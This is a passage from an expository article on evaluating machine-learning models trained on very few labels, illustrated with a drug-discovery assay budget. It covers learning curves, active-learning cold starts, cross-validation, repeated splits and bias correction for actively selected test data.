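Here $S_n$ is a random training set of $n$ labelled items, $A$ is the training procedure, and $R$ is the risk of the model it produces. The expectation averages over training sets because two random sets of 40 compounds can produce quite different models. In practice, researchers train on many random subsets of each size and average the test errors. Yan and colleagues used 25 repeats, with training sizes that started at 16 and grew by about 9% at each step.

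A fixed split with 80% of the data in training gives one point near the far end of this curve. For the 118,254 measured scores in KIBA, that point is at about 94,600 training labels, so it doesn't show the error with 40 labels.

This matters most when the curves of two models cross. Suppose the team is choosing between a simple model A and a more flexible model B, and that their average errors on the enzyme assay follow

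$$C_A(n)=0.46+\frac{2}{\sqrt n},\qquad C_B(n)=0.26+\frac{4}{\sqrt n}.$$

Model B can eventually reach a lower error, but it needs more data. The curves meet at 100 labels, where $2/\sqrt n = 0.20$.

| Training labels | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 160 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 320 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

B would do much better than A on a benchmark with 320 training labels. In the project, however, A is more accurate after the first and second batches, when the team needs predictions to choose the next batch. A project with a budget of 100 assays would end before B became more accurate.

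Real curves sometimes cross like this. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) found that boosted decision trees did better with smaller training sets and a neural network did better with larger ones. But they don't always cross. *An open benchmark for machine learning-based polymer property prediction* (2026) compared models that read a polymer's chemical graph with models that use precomputed descriptors. Earlier work had found the graph models ahead only above about 1,000 training items. In the benchmark, they had the lowest error at every training size from 300 up, on both experimental and simulated properties. Neither study shows what happens at 40 labels, so a team can't assume that simple models always do better when data are scarce.

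More labels don't always help either. Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of their curves deviated significantly from the steady fall and flattening that people usually assume. For linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with straight boundaries, error can rise to a peak when the number of training items is close to the number of input features. If the drug team described each compound with 200 features, that peak would come around the fifth batch. These results come from classification datasets and mostly default model settings, and Yan and colleagues have not yet checked whether tuning would remove the irregularities.

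Early results can also mislead a team about which model to keep. Yan and colleagues simulated a common shortcut called successive halving, which trains all candidate models on a little data, drops the worst and trains the rest on more data. It almost always found the best model or the runner-up when the candidates' learning curves rarely crossed, but was less reliable when they crossed often. The team in the example would keep the wrong model if it discarded B after the first batch.

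### The area under the learning curve

Researchers often reduce a learning curve to one number, its normalised area. Treerath and Pittorino (2026), in *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models*, compute it as

$$\mathrm{AULC}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t\,\bar y_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t},\qquad \bar y_t=\tfrac12\,(y_{t-1}+y_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the number of labels in batch $t$ and $y_t$ is the test score after that batch, with $y_0$ the score at the start. Each term in the upper sum is the average score over one batch multiplied by the number of labels in the batch. Dividing by the total number of labels added gives the average height of the curve between the first measurement and the last. If $y$ is an error, a smaller area is better.

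In the example, the area between 40 and 400 labels is 0.61 for model A and 0.57 for model B, so B wins. If the team stops at 120 labels, the areas are 0.70 and 0.73, so A wins. Reporting only one area hides this change in ranking. The area up to 120 labels also hides that B has overtaken A by that point, with an error of 0.63 against 0.64.

Treerath and Pittorino report a real case from a vehicle recognition dataset. They scored models by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true classes beyond what chance would produce. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One selection strategy had a larger area than another, 0.833 to 0.794, but at 100 labels the second strategy scored higher, 0.989 to 0.966. The first is preferable if people use the predictions throughout the project, and the second if only the final model matters.

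The horizontal axis also omits the labels used for testing. Treerath and Pittorino held out 30% of each dataset. For the larger datasets, that meant using 3,000 labelled items to test a model trained on at most 100. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends publishing the learning curves themselves, so that readers can compute whatever summary fits their budget.

### When guided selection does worse than random choice

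A selection strategy is meant to make the curve fall faster, but at the start of a project it can slow the fall, for two main reasons.

One problem with starting from few labels is that the model's uncertainty estimates are poor. A common strategy, margin sampling, picks the items whose two most likely classes are closest in probability. If a model gives a compound a 52% chance of being active and a 48% chance of being inactive, the margin is 0.04, and the compound goes near the top of the list for labeling. A small margin may well mark a difficult case after thousands of labels, but after ten it may only reflect which compounds the team happened to measure. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) also attributes the cold-start problem to unreliable uncertainty estimates when labels are scarce. Even a correct estimate can point to a useless item, since the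 most uncertain items in noisy data may be outliers, as Treerath and Pittorino warn.

The other reason is that a batch chosen by uncertainty can come from a narrow part of the catalogue. If the model is uncertain about one compound, it is usually uncertain about the compound's close variants too. The 40 highest-ranked candidates might all belong to the unfamiliar family that makes up a tenth of the catalogue. Their results would overlap heavily and teach the model little about the other nine tenths. A random batch of 40 would include about four compounds from that family and 36 from elsewhere.

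*Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence of the problem. The researchers tested several strategies for choosing which images to label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. In the low-budget test, they started with 250 labels for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, then added the same number in each of seven rounds. None of the strategies consistently beat random choice on either dataset. Some did considerably worse, especially when the models also learned from the unlabelled images (semi-supervised learning).

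Mittal and colleagues also found that weak training had exaggerated the benefits of guided selection at larger budgets. Starting from 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels and training on the original images alone, the best strategy beat random choice by 3.2 percentage points. When they added altered copies of the training images, as is standard practice, all the strategies finished within 0.4 points of each other. They speculated, but did not test, that guided selection makes the labelled images unrepresentative, and that this harm outweighs the benefit of the "interesting" images.

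Their smallest training set was still more than half the drug team's entire budget. Treerath and Pittorino worked closer to the team's scale, using 20 datasets of tables. They started with one randomly chosen labelled row per class and added ten labels at a time up to 100. Their model was TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of the other rows without retraining.

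Measured by area under the curve, margin sampling beat random choice on 12 datasets, tied on two and lost on six. On a bank marketing dataset it scored 0.158, against 0.258 for random choice. Many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between repeats, so the six losses are stronger evidence that margin sampling doesn't reliably help than that random choice is better.

A strategy that spreads the labels out as widely as possible, by always picking the item farthest from everything already labelled, did worse than random choice on 15 of the 20 datasets. Such items are often outliers. A hybrid strategy did better than random choice on 15 of the 20. It keeps the more uncertain half of the pool, divides that half into as many clusters as there are places in the batch, and labels the item nearest the centre of each cluster. This avoids both near-duplicates and the most extreme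 items.

Better uncertainty estimates may not be enough either. *probly* (2026) compared many ways of producing them. On tabular data, none beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most failed to beat an ordinary model with examples chosen at random for labeling.

Other results favour guided selection. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), two informed strategies, including one based on uncertainty alone, often improved faster than random choice in the early rounds on one tabular dataset and were still ahead at the end. On a collection of newsgroup messages, the uncertainty strategy and random choice both did poorly. Each round added 100 labels, which was the entire budget in Treerath and Pittorino's study. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and a strategy that fails for the first 50 labels may still be worth using at 500.

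According to *SUGFW+*, most methods choose the first batch by running the unlabelled items through a network trained on other data, grouping them by the features it produces, and picking representatives from the groups. A random first batch is a reasonable alternative because it needs no assumptions about which features matter and gives the team an unbiased sample of the catalogue.

### Guess-and-Learn

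Learning curves and their areas describe the error on a separate test set. Arnold (2025), in *Guess-and-Learn (G&L)*, instead counts the mistakes that a model makes while it is acquiring its labels. The model starts with no labels from the task and repeats four steps:

1. Select one item from the pool.
2. Predict its label, with no option to abstain.
3. Receive the true label.
4. Update the model, either immediately or once a batch is complete.

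After $t$ items, the score is the number of wrong predictions so far,

$$E_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i\neq y_i\},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the true label. The full protocol continues until the pool is empty, and a lower total is better. The test requires no separate labels, since each answer first scores a prediction and then becomes training data.

The benchmark has four tracks. The model starts either from random weights ("scratch") or from earlier training on other data ("pretrained"), and it updates either after every item ("online") or after a batch, normally of 50 items. In the pretrained online track, only a new final layer learns from the labels, while in the pretrained batch track the whole network does.

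Arnold used two datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and AG News, which contains news articles to be sorted by topic. The digit models were k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar known items; a perceptron, a simple linear classifier; a small image network; and two large pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The news models were text versions of k-nearest neighbours and the perceptron, plus BERT, a pretrained language model. Arnold combined these models with five selection strategies: random choice, one that takes the items the model is most confident about, and three that take the most uncertain ones. Most results cover the first 300 labels.

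On the digits, ViT-B/16 did best on the pretrained batch track, where it made 136 mistakes in 300 predictions with random selection. Guessing among ten digits would produce about 270. k-nearest neighbours, starting from scratch and updating after every item, made roughly 80 to 100. The perceptron also did well early on. With random selection it made fewer mistakes than either k-nearest neighbours or the small network, although k-nearest neighbours did better than the perceptron in Arnold's comparison across all strategies.

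Arnold concludes that small models can adapt faster than large ones, but the update schedule accounts for part of the difference. With batches of 50, ViT-B/16 predicts the first 50 digits before its new final layer has learned anything, so about 45 of its 136 mistakes come from guessing that no batch-trained model could avoid. It makes the other 91 or so in the next 250 predictions, and that 36% error rate is still poor for such an easy task. Immediate updates didn't help either, since ViT-B/16 did worse on the online track than on the batch track.

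Pretraining clearly helped on the news articles. Training all of BERT's layers led to the fewest mistakes, about 80 to 130 in 300, while training only the final layer led to more.

For comparison, Arnold estimates that an ideal learner would make only 7 to 12 mistakes on the digits. This learner has already sorted the images perfectly into ten groups and only has to find out which digit each group represents. When $j$ digits remain unassigned, it guesses wrong with probability $1-1/j$. The expected number of mistakes is therefore

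$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac1j\right)\approx 7.07,$$

and a few ambiguous images account for the rest. Perfect sorting is most of the task, however, so the estimate is better read as an illustration than as a target. Arnold presents it as a rough reference, not a proven limit.

A low mistake count doesn't show that a selection strategy helped the model learn faster. For the small image network, choosing the most confident items first gave the fewest mistakes, and all three uncertainty strategies did worse than random choice. Arnold suggests that the uncertainty strategies bring the ambiguous digits forward, which would raise their counts even if those digits were excellent training examples. The pool contains 10,000 digits, so a strategy that starts with easy ones can postpone most of the hard ones beyond the 300th prediction. Counting mistakes over the whole pool would be fairer because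 every strategy would then be scored on the same items.

The score suits work in which each wrong prediction does some harm, such as a system that has to answer users while it learns. In the drug project, an assay costs the same whether or not the model predicted its result correctly. The team also measures only 2% of its catalogue, while the full protocol requires labeling everything. *Guess-and-Learn* shows early failures, but its score doesn't directly measure what an experimental project gains from its labels.

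### Whether pretrained models remove the cold start

Pretraining can improve performance when labels are few. In Treerath and Pittorino's study, the pretrained model TabPFN with randomly chosen labels had a larger area under the learning curve than CatBoost, a standard decision-tree method, with margin sampling on 15 of the 20 datasets. Changing the model often helped more than carefully choosing which examples to label. TabPFN still needed at least one label from each class to start, and an unlucky first few could bias what followed. On one software-defect dataset, every strategy scored below 0.16 at 100 labels, barely better than chance. Pretraining on other tables could not make up for the missing relationship between that dataset's features and its labels.

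The advantage is less consistent in chemistry. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (Guo and Ding, 2026) compared four families of model on 26 drug-related properties. Classical methods had the best score in 47.4% of the comparisons, and pretrained models that read molecules as text did in 28.8%. The scoring favoured the pretrained models, because Guo and Ding reported their best result on the held-out data during training. But all the models trained on four fifths of each dataset, so these results again show performance with many labels and don't rule out a larger benefit from pretraining at 40 labels.

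The most direct test is to query a pretrained model without giving it any labels. Liang and colleagues did this on a subset of 800 drugs, with prompts that included facts about each drug's enzymes and targets. For pairs of unseen drugs, the open-weight language models had AUCs of 0.46 to 0.55, about the same as guessing, while GPT-4o reached 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.751. Further training raised the open-weight models' AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.80, but it used more than 50,000 recorded interactions.

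The results for GPT-4o and Claude show that a project doesn't always have to start from guesswork, and newer models may do better. But Liang and colleagues tested approved drugs with a published literature, and they caution that their test is not a trial on investigational drugs. A language model would have much less to draw on for a company's unpublished chemical series, so pretraining is likely to shorten the cold start for most new assays but not remove it. The team would also need labels to check the predictions. Liang and colleagues could report an AUC of 0.751 only because they already had several thousand labelled pairs to test against.

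## The cost of holding labels back for testing

A team with 400 assays has no labels to spare for testing. It can't train on a compound's result while that compound is in the test set, so each assay used for testing leaves the model one fewer label to train on. But if the team tests on only a few compounds, the score is too imprecise to act on.

### The sampling error of a test score

Suppose the team only needs to know whether each compound is active, and scores its model by accuracy, the share of test compounds it classifies correctly. Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy over the catalogue. For a randomly drawn test compound, let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since $Z^2=Z$, its variance is

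$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2]-\mathbb{E}[Z]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 50 test labels and a measured accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.057. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±0.11, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Halving the width of this interval takes 200 labels, which is four times as many and half the team's budget.

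After the first batch of 40 compounds, a four-to-one split leaves eight for testing, which gives an interval of about ±0.28. The formula is also unreliable with so few. If the model gets all eight right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although an exact calculation allows a true accuracy as low as 0.63.

Comparing two models takes even more labels. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the other 0.85, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model has its own independent test set, each set needs

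$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.80(0.20)+0.85(0.15)\big]}{0.05^2}\approx 900$$

labels, or 1,800 in all.

Testing both models on the same compounds takes fewer labels, because compounds that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. Let $d$ be the share of compounds that exactly one model gets right. The bracket in the formula then becomes $d-0.05^2$. One shared set of about 460 labels is enough if the models disagree on 15% of compounds, or about 310 if they disagree on 10%. Even using 310 labels for testing would leave the team only 90 for training.

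### Dividing 400 labels

The same reasoning applies when the team predicts strength instead of activity. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by $\sqrt n$. The table below uses the invented learning curve for the flexible model B, $0.26+4/\sqrt n$, and assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve.

| Test labels | Training labels | Expected error | 95% margin on the measured error |
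|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 0.47 | ±0.15 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.47 | ±0.11 |
| 80 | 320 | 0.48 | ±0.08 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.54 | ±0.06 |

At the end of the project, holding back 80 of the 400 labels for testing raises the model's error by only 0.02 compared with training on all of them, and the team can still refit on the full set after the test. Holding back 200 labels instead of 80 isn't worthwhile, because it raises the model's error by another 0.06 and narrows the test's margin of error by only 0.02.

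Holding labels back for testing does more harm early on. If the team buys its 80 test labels first, it uses two of its ten batches before training anything, but if it waits, it has no trustworthy score while choosing compounds.

Deciding when to stop buying labels raises the same problem. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* points out that stopping at a target performance is preferable in principle, but requires a labelled validation set to track progress. *The Use of Unlabeled Data versus Labeled Data for Stopping Active Learning* (2019) compared validation sets of 50 to 1,000 labels in text classification. The smaller sets gave more erratic scores, and the paper settled on 500 labels, which is more than the drug team's whole budget. Stopping rules that used only unlabelled items worked as well or better. These rules can indicate when to stop, but the team still wouldn't have measured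 its model's error.

### Cross-validation and its two costs

Cross-validation is the usual way to avoid permanently holding labels back from training. In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides its 40 labels into five groups of eight, called folds. It trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once, then averages the five results. The team uses every label for both training and testing, and can then fit its final model on all 40.

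One drawback is that each tested model has less training data than the final one. On the invented curve for the simple model A, $0.46+2/\sqrt n$, the error is 0.78 with all 40 labels, 0.81 with the 32 that five-fold cross-validation trains on, and 0.91 with the 20 that two-fold trains on. With 400 labels, the error under five-fold would be only about 0.01 higher than with the full set.

The other drawback of the five-fold procedure is that the folds aren't independent. Any two training sets share 24 of their 32 compounds, and each test compound is used to train the other four models. The five scores therefore contain less information than scores from five separate experiments would, and the spread between them is an unreliable measure of the error of their average.

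In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) repeatedly cross-validated a linear classifier on simulated data. The classifier's true accuracy was about 75%, and he compared each cross-validation score with its accuracy on 10,000 new items. With 100 labels, 90% of the scores fell within roughly 10 percentage points of the truth, compared with about 7 points under the ideal binomial calculation. Error bars based on the spread across folds were, at best, about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of compounds, adapted these simulations to AUC and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

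Noise in scores from small samples is especially misleading when a team tries many settings and keeps the best. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces or places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have scored above 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, their cross-validation scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, some reached 71%, so a researcher who reported only the best variant would have claimed an effect that wasn't there.

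### Assessing a model from its own 20 labels

In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) asked whether a team can evaluate its model using only the labels it has already bought. They deliberately chose an easy problem. Each item is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier splits them at zero and is right 93% of the time.

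In one experiment, a classifier trained on 100 random items was scored on 1,000 random test sets at each of several sizes. Scores from five or ten items varied widely. This is mathematically expected, since even the best classifier would get a perfect score on about 71% of five-item test sets and 25% of 20-item sets.

Kottke and colleagues ran two-fold, five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation on 20 labelled items. The average estimate came closer to the true accuracy as the training part grew from ten items in two-fold to 19 in leave-one-out. There is only one way to divide 20 items into 20 folds, so repeating leave-one-out gives no information about its variability. For the other methods, they reshuffled the folds 50 times but always used the same 20 labelled items, so the spread of the results doesn't show how much the estimate would change with a different 20.

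Kottke and colleagues also compared five ways of estimating accuracy from 10, 30 or 50 labels, including cross-validation and the classifier's own confidence. Cross-validation did well with 50 randomly drawn labels. It underestimated accuracy when most of the labels came from the difficult region between the classes, as they do under many selection strategies, and weighting the labels to correct for their selection did not fix this. The researchers concluded that none of the five methods was reliable. They ran each condition only once, on one artificial dataset, so the experiment shows that these methods can fail on an easy problem but not how often they fail in practice.

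### Repeating the split

A team can also get more out of its labels by splitting them many times. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much this helps. They set aside a random fifth of the labels for testing, train on the rest, and record the score. They repeat this with a new random split each time and average the scores over $K$ splits.

If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the scores from two splits have covariance $\tau$, the variance of the average is

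$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

Adding splits shrinks the first term, but the second approaches $\tau$. A standard approximation for $\tau$ is the test fraction times $\sigma^2$, which here is $0.2\sigma^2$. Under this approximation, most of the benefit comes from the first five splits, and many researchers stop at five.

Eve and colleagues express the benefit as a *sample gain*. A gain of 4 means that the average over repeated splits is as precise as a single split with a test set four times as large. To measure it, they needed to know each model's true error, so they took datasets far larger than any small project would have and divided each into three parts:

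- The study set plays the role of the small project's data, and all the repeated splits come from it.
- The outer set supplies larger and larger test sets for a single model.
- The benchmarking set, with 100,000 to 600,000 items, gives a near-exact value for each model's true error.

For each split, subtracting the model's near-exact error from its measured error left only the noise from testing on too few items. Repeating the whole experiment with many different study sets showed how large a single test set had to be to match the noise of the $K$-split average.

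The experiments used simulated data with a numerical target, images of lymph-node tissue that may contain cancer, and Yelp reviews with ratings from one to five. The simulations used four methods: ridge regression (a linear model that penalizes large coefficients), an ensemble of decision trees, a small neural network, and a linear model built on random features. Four image networks classified the tissue, and three language models predicted the review ratings. The table shows the range of gains across methods.

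| Data | Training labels | Gain from 5 splits | Gain from 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 2.7–3.6 | 4.1–8.6 |
| Tissue images | 400 | 4.6–5.9 | 7.6–11.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 1,000 | 2.9–3.7 | 6.1–11.1 |
| Simulated | 100 | 2.6–5.1 | 4.0–10.5 |
| Simulated | 30 | 2.6–3.6 | 4.1–6.5 |
| Simulated | 10 | 2.3–2.7 | 2.8–4.0 |
| Simulated | 5 | 1.6–2.3 | 2.2–2.9 |

The benefit continues past five splits. With 200 splits and 1,000 simulated training labels, the gain reached about 5 for ridge regression and 15 for random features. The figures for real data are less certain. For example, the highest gain on the tissue images was 11.1, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.7.

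In the simulations with 5 to 100 training labels, 20 repeated splits gave as precise a score as a single test set 2.2 to 10.5 times larger. The row with 30 training labels is the closest match to the drug team's first batch. If the simulated gains carried over, 20 splits of the team's 40 compounds would give as precise a score as a single test set of about 33 to 52 compounds, instead of eight. This would require no extra assays, only 20 rounds of training, which take little time for a small model. An accuracy of 0.80 would still be uncertain by more than 0.10 in either direction.

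The gain varies because some methods make the same mistakes on every split. Ridge regression fits nearly the same line each time, so a compound it predicts badly in one split will probably be a bad prediction in the next. A neural network may miss different compounds each time, and averaging then removes more of the noise. Eve and colleagues measure this with the *redundancy* $\omega$, which is the correlation between two models' errors on items that both splits tested, multiplied by the test fraction. The gain is then roughly

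$$G_K\approx\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

With 20 splits, the predicted gain is about 4 when redundancy is 0.20 and about 10 when it is 0.05. A team can compute the redundancy after three splits and stop if it is high. In a test on 243 simulated set-ups, none of the runs with redundancy in the top third went on to reach a gain of 8 at 20 splits.

Retraining on the same split helps much less than using fresh splits. With 100 simulated training labels, retraining the small neural network 20 times on one fixed split gave a gain of 2.1, while using 20 fresh splits gave 6.7. Ridge regression gained nothing from retraining on the same split because it produces the same model every time.

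### Where repeated splitting stops working

The gain is smallest when labels are scarcest. With five training labels, a test fold contains only one or two items, so even the highest gain in the table gives the equivalent of at most six test items. Eve and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the greater influence of each item in a small set. An item tested in one split strongly affects the models trained on it in the others. The redundancy check also becomes unreliable below about 20 labels. With ten labels, they could compute it after three splits in only a third of the runs.

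The one real dataset tested at this scale showed larger gains than the simulations. With 24 training images of tissue, using 20 splits was equivalent to having a test set 8.1 to 20.6 times as large, depending on the network and the measure of error. These estimates come from only 50 repeats and have wide intervals, so they are weak evidence that real gains will exceed the simulated ones.

Repeated splitting can also rank two models correctly without showing that the difference between them is real. With 80 training images, the network DenseNet121 was truly better than WideResNet101_2. A single split ranked them correctly in 70% of runs, and 20 splits did so in every run. But a standard significance test on the same 20 splits detected the difference in only 6% of runs. In nine of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, the test never detected it. The test corrects for the overlap between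 splits, and that correction doesn't shrink as splits are added.

For a drug project, the method's most serious limit is that it assumes independent draws from one distribution. More splits make the score steadier, but they don't correct for using a model to select which compounds to label, or for a new chemical series in the next batch. The method therefore suits a random first batch much better than the labels accumulated by the eighth batch.

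### Labels that published studies leave out of the count

Research papers often report good results from few labels but leave many others out of the count. This is harmless when the extra labels are used only to measure the result. Eve and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of labels to measure the sample gain, but a project that uses their method needs none of them. It is a problem when the method itself depends on the extra labels, for example to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training, because a project that wanted the same result would have to buy them too.

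Researchers in semi-supervised learning, where models also learn from unlabelled items, have known about this problem for years. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), which introduced one such method, acknowledges that a real project would not have the large labelled validation set it used. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) found that researchers usually tuned their settings on validation sets significantly larger than the labelled part of the training data. With the validation set cut to a more realistic 10% of the training set, the scores were too noisy to tell the methods apart. But the practice continued, and *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) cites a study whose validation set was more than 50 times the size of its labelled training set.

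*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) found that most active learning papers don't say how they chose their settings or whether they used a validation set. Its more careful protocol tunes on a validation set five times the size of the starting budget. For CIFAR-10, the smallest starting budget is 50 labels and the validation set adds 250, so the experiment begins with 300. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) states the fair rule that labels held back for validation count towards the total acquired.

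Counting them can change a claim of label savings completely. Suppose random choice needs $r$ training labels to reach some accuracy, guided selection needs $a$, and both use $v$ validation labels. The true saving is

$$1-\frac{a+v}{r+v}=\frac{r-a}{r+v}.$$

If random selection needs $r=500$ training labels and guided selection needs $a=180$, guided selection appears to save 64% of the labels. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* reports the same average saving across seven studies. If both approaches also use 500 validation labels, the saving drops to 32%. If random selection works well enough with default settings to need no validation set, but guided selection still needs one, the guided project uses 680 labels, 180 more than the random one.

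A project could also train on the validation labels directly. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this for weakly supervised learning, which replaces most human labels with cheap, error-prone ones from sources such as keyword rules. Across eight text datasets, the specialised methods tested beat the cheap labels only when they had correct human labels for validation. Training a standard language model on those validation labels did better than all of these methods in almost every case. For most of the classification tasks, direct training caught up with 10 to 20 correct labels per class, although one name-finding task took about 400 sentences. With fewer than five per class, the specialised method that Zhu and colleagues examined most closely was still ahead. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) has since turned the comparison into a benchmark, which counts weak supervision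 as useful only if it clearly beats a model trained on the validation labels alone.

It is hard to choose a method's settings without extra labels. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested methods that learn a task from a handful of examples, with no other labels for choosing their settings. Prompts chosen by cross-validation were only slightly better than prompts chosen at random, and much worse than those chosen with held-out labels. For one leading method, choosing the settings without held-out labels lowered performance by 2–10% across eight tasks. A team at this stage may do better to fix its settings in advance, based on experience with similar assays, than to use its first labels to search for the best settings.

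## Testing on labels that a model chose

After eight batches, the drug team has 320 labelled compounds. It chose the first 40 at random and used a selection strategy to choose the other 280. To evaluate its current model, the team could hold out a random fifth of the 320, or 64 compounds, for testing and train on the rest. The test set would then be a random sample of the labelled compounds, not of the whole catalogue. If the strategy favours compounds that are hard to predict, the test set will contain too many of them, and the measured error will be higher than the model's error across the catalogue.

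A pool of ten items shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.1 on each of eight easy items and 1.0 on each of two hard ones. Its risk over the pool is (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.28. If a strategy picks each hard item with probability 0.3 and each easy item with probability 0.05, the expected loss on a single pick is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, more than twice the risk. A strategy that favours easy items underestimates the risk. If it picked each hard item with probability 0.02 and each easy item with probability 0.12, the expected loss would be 0.136, about half the risk.

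In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on 1,620 ten-second recordings of 15 kinds of place. They knew every label, so they could compare a classifier's accuracy on a chosen subset with its accuracy on all the recordings. Random subsets gave the correct accuracy on average over 500 repeats, although individual small subsets were often far off. Choosing recordings by uncertainty, distance from one another or clustering gave substantially biased scores. For example, picking recordings as far apart as possible made the classifier look worse than it was.

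### Weighting each pick by its probability

Survey statisticians have a standard remedy, which is to count each pick in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the pool has $N$ items and the strategy picks item $i$ with probability $q_i$, its loss $\ell_i$ gets the weight $1/(Nq_i)$. In the example, a hard item gets the weight 1/(10 × 0.3) = 1/3 and an easy one 1/(10 × 0.05) = 2. The expected weighted loss is then 0.6 × 1/3 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is the risk. This works for any set of probabilities above zero, because they cancel:

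$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{Nq_i}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i .$$

A real project makes many picks and doesn't pay for the same label twice. After each pick the pool is smaller, and the strategy may change its probabilities in response to the new label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, extended the weighting to this situation. Let $i_m$ be the item picked at step $m$, and let $q_m(i_m)$ be the probability that the strategy gave it at that step, given all the earlier picks. They first form the quantity

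$$a_m=\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N\,q_m(i_m)}+\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}.$$

The first term estimates the total loss on the remaining items, by the same cancellation as before. The second term adds up the losses on the items already picked, which the team knows exactly. Both are divided by $N$. The expected value of $a_m$ is therefore the risk over the whole pool, whatever the earlier picks were.

Suppose the first pick was a hard item and the strategy keeps the selection probabilities of the other nine in the same proportions. The remaining hard item now has probability 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, and each easy item has 0.05/0.7 = 0.07. The first item's known loss contributes 1.0/10 = 0.1 to $a_2$. If the second pick is hard, $a_2$ is 0.1 + 0.233 = 0.333, and if it is easy, $a_2$ is 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.24. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, is again 0.28.

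A simple average of the $a_m$ is unbiased, but it gives early picks too much influence. If chance picked all ten items in turn, the first loss would have a weight of 1.9 and the last a weight of 0.1, even though the team would then know the exact risk. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by averaging the $a_m$ with coefficients that depend only on $N$, $m$ and the total number of picks, $M$. Because chance plays no part in these coefficients, the result is still unbiased. They call it the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

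$$\hat R_{\mathrm{LURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m=\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)\,r_m}{N-m},\qquad r_m=\frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m(i_m)}.$$

Here $v_m$ is the weight on the loss from pick $m$. At that step $N-m+1$ items are left, so random choice would give each one a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$. The ratio $r_m$ divides this by the probability the strategy gave the item it picked. An item usually gets a weight below 1 if the strategy was more likely to pick it than random choice, and a weight above 1 if the strategy was less likely to. Under random choice every weight is 1, and LURE becomes the plain average. In the example, if the first pick is hard and the second is easy, the weights are 0.41 and 1.56. LURE then gives 0.28, while the plain average of the two losses is 0.55.

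The drug team could use LURE even though it buys 40 compounds at a time. It would draw the 40 one at a time, using the model's scores, and record the probability of each draw.

### Where the correction fails

Most selection strategies rank the pool and take the top items, so items further down have no chance of selection. LURE can't account for those items, and Farquhar and colleagues show that its estimate falls short by their total loss divided by $N$. If a strategy in the ten-item pool chose only between the two hard items, with equal probability, each would get a weight of 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2. The estimate from one pick would be 0.20, which leaves out the 0.08 that comes from the easy items.

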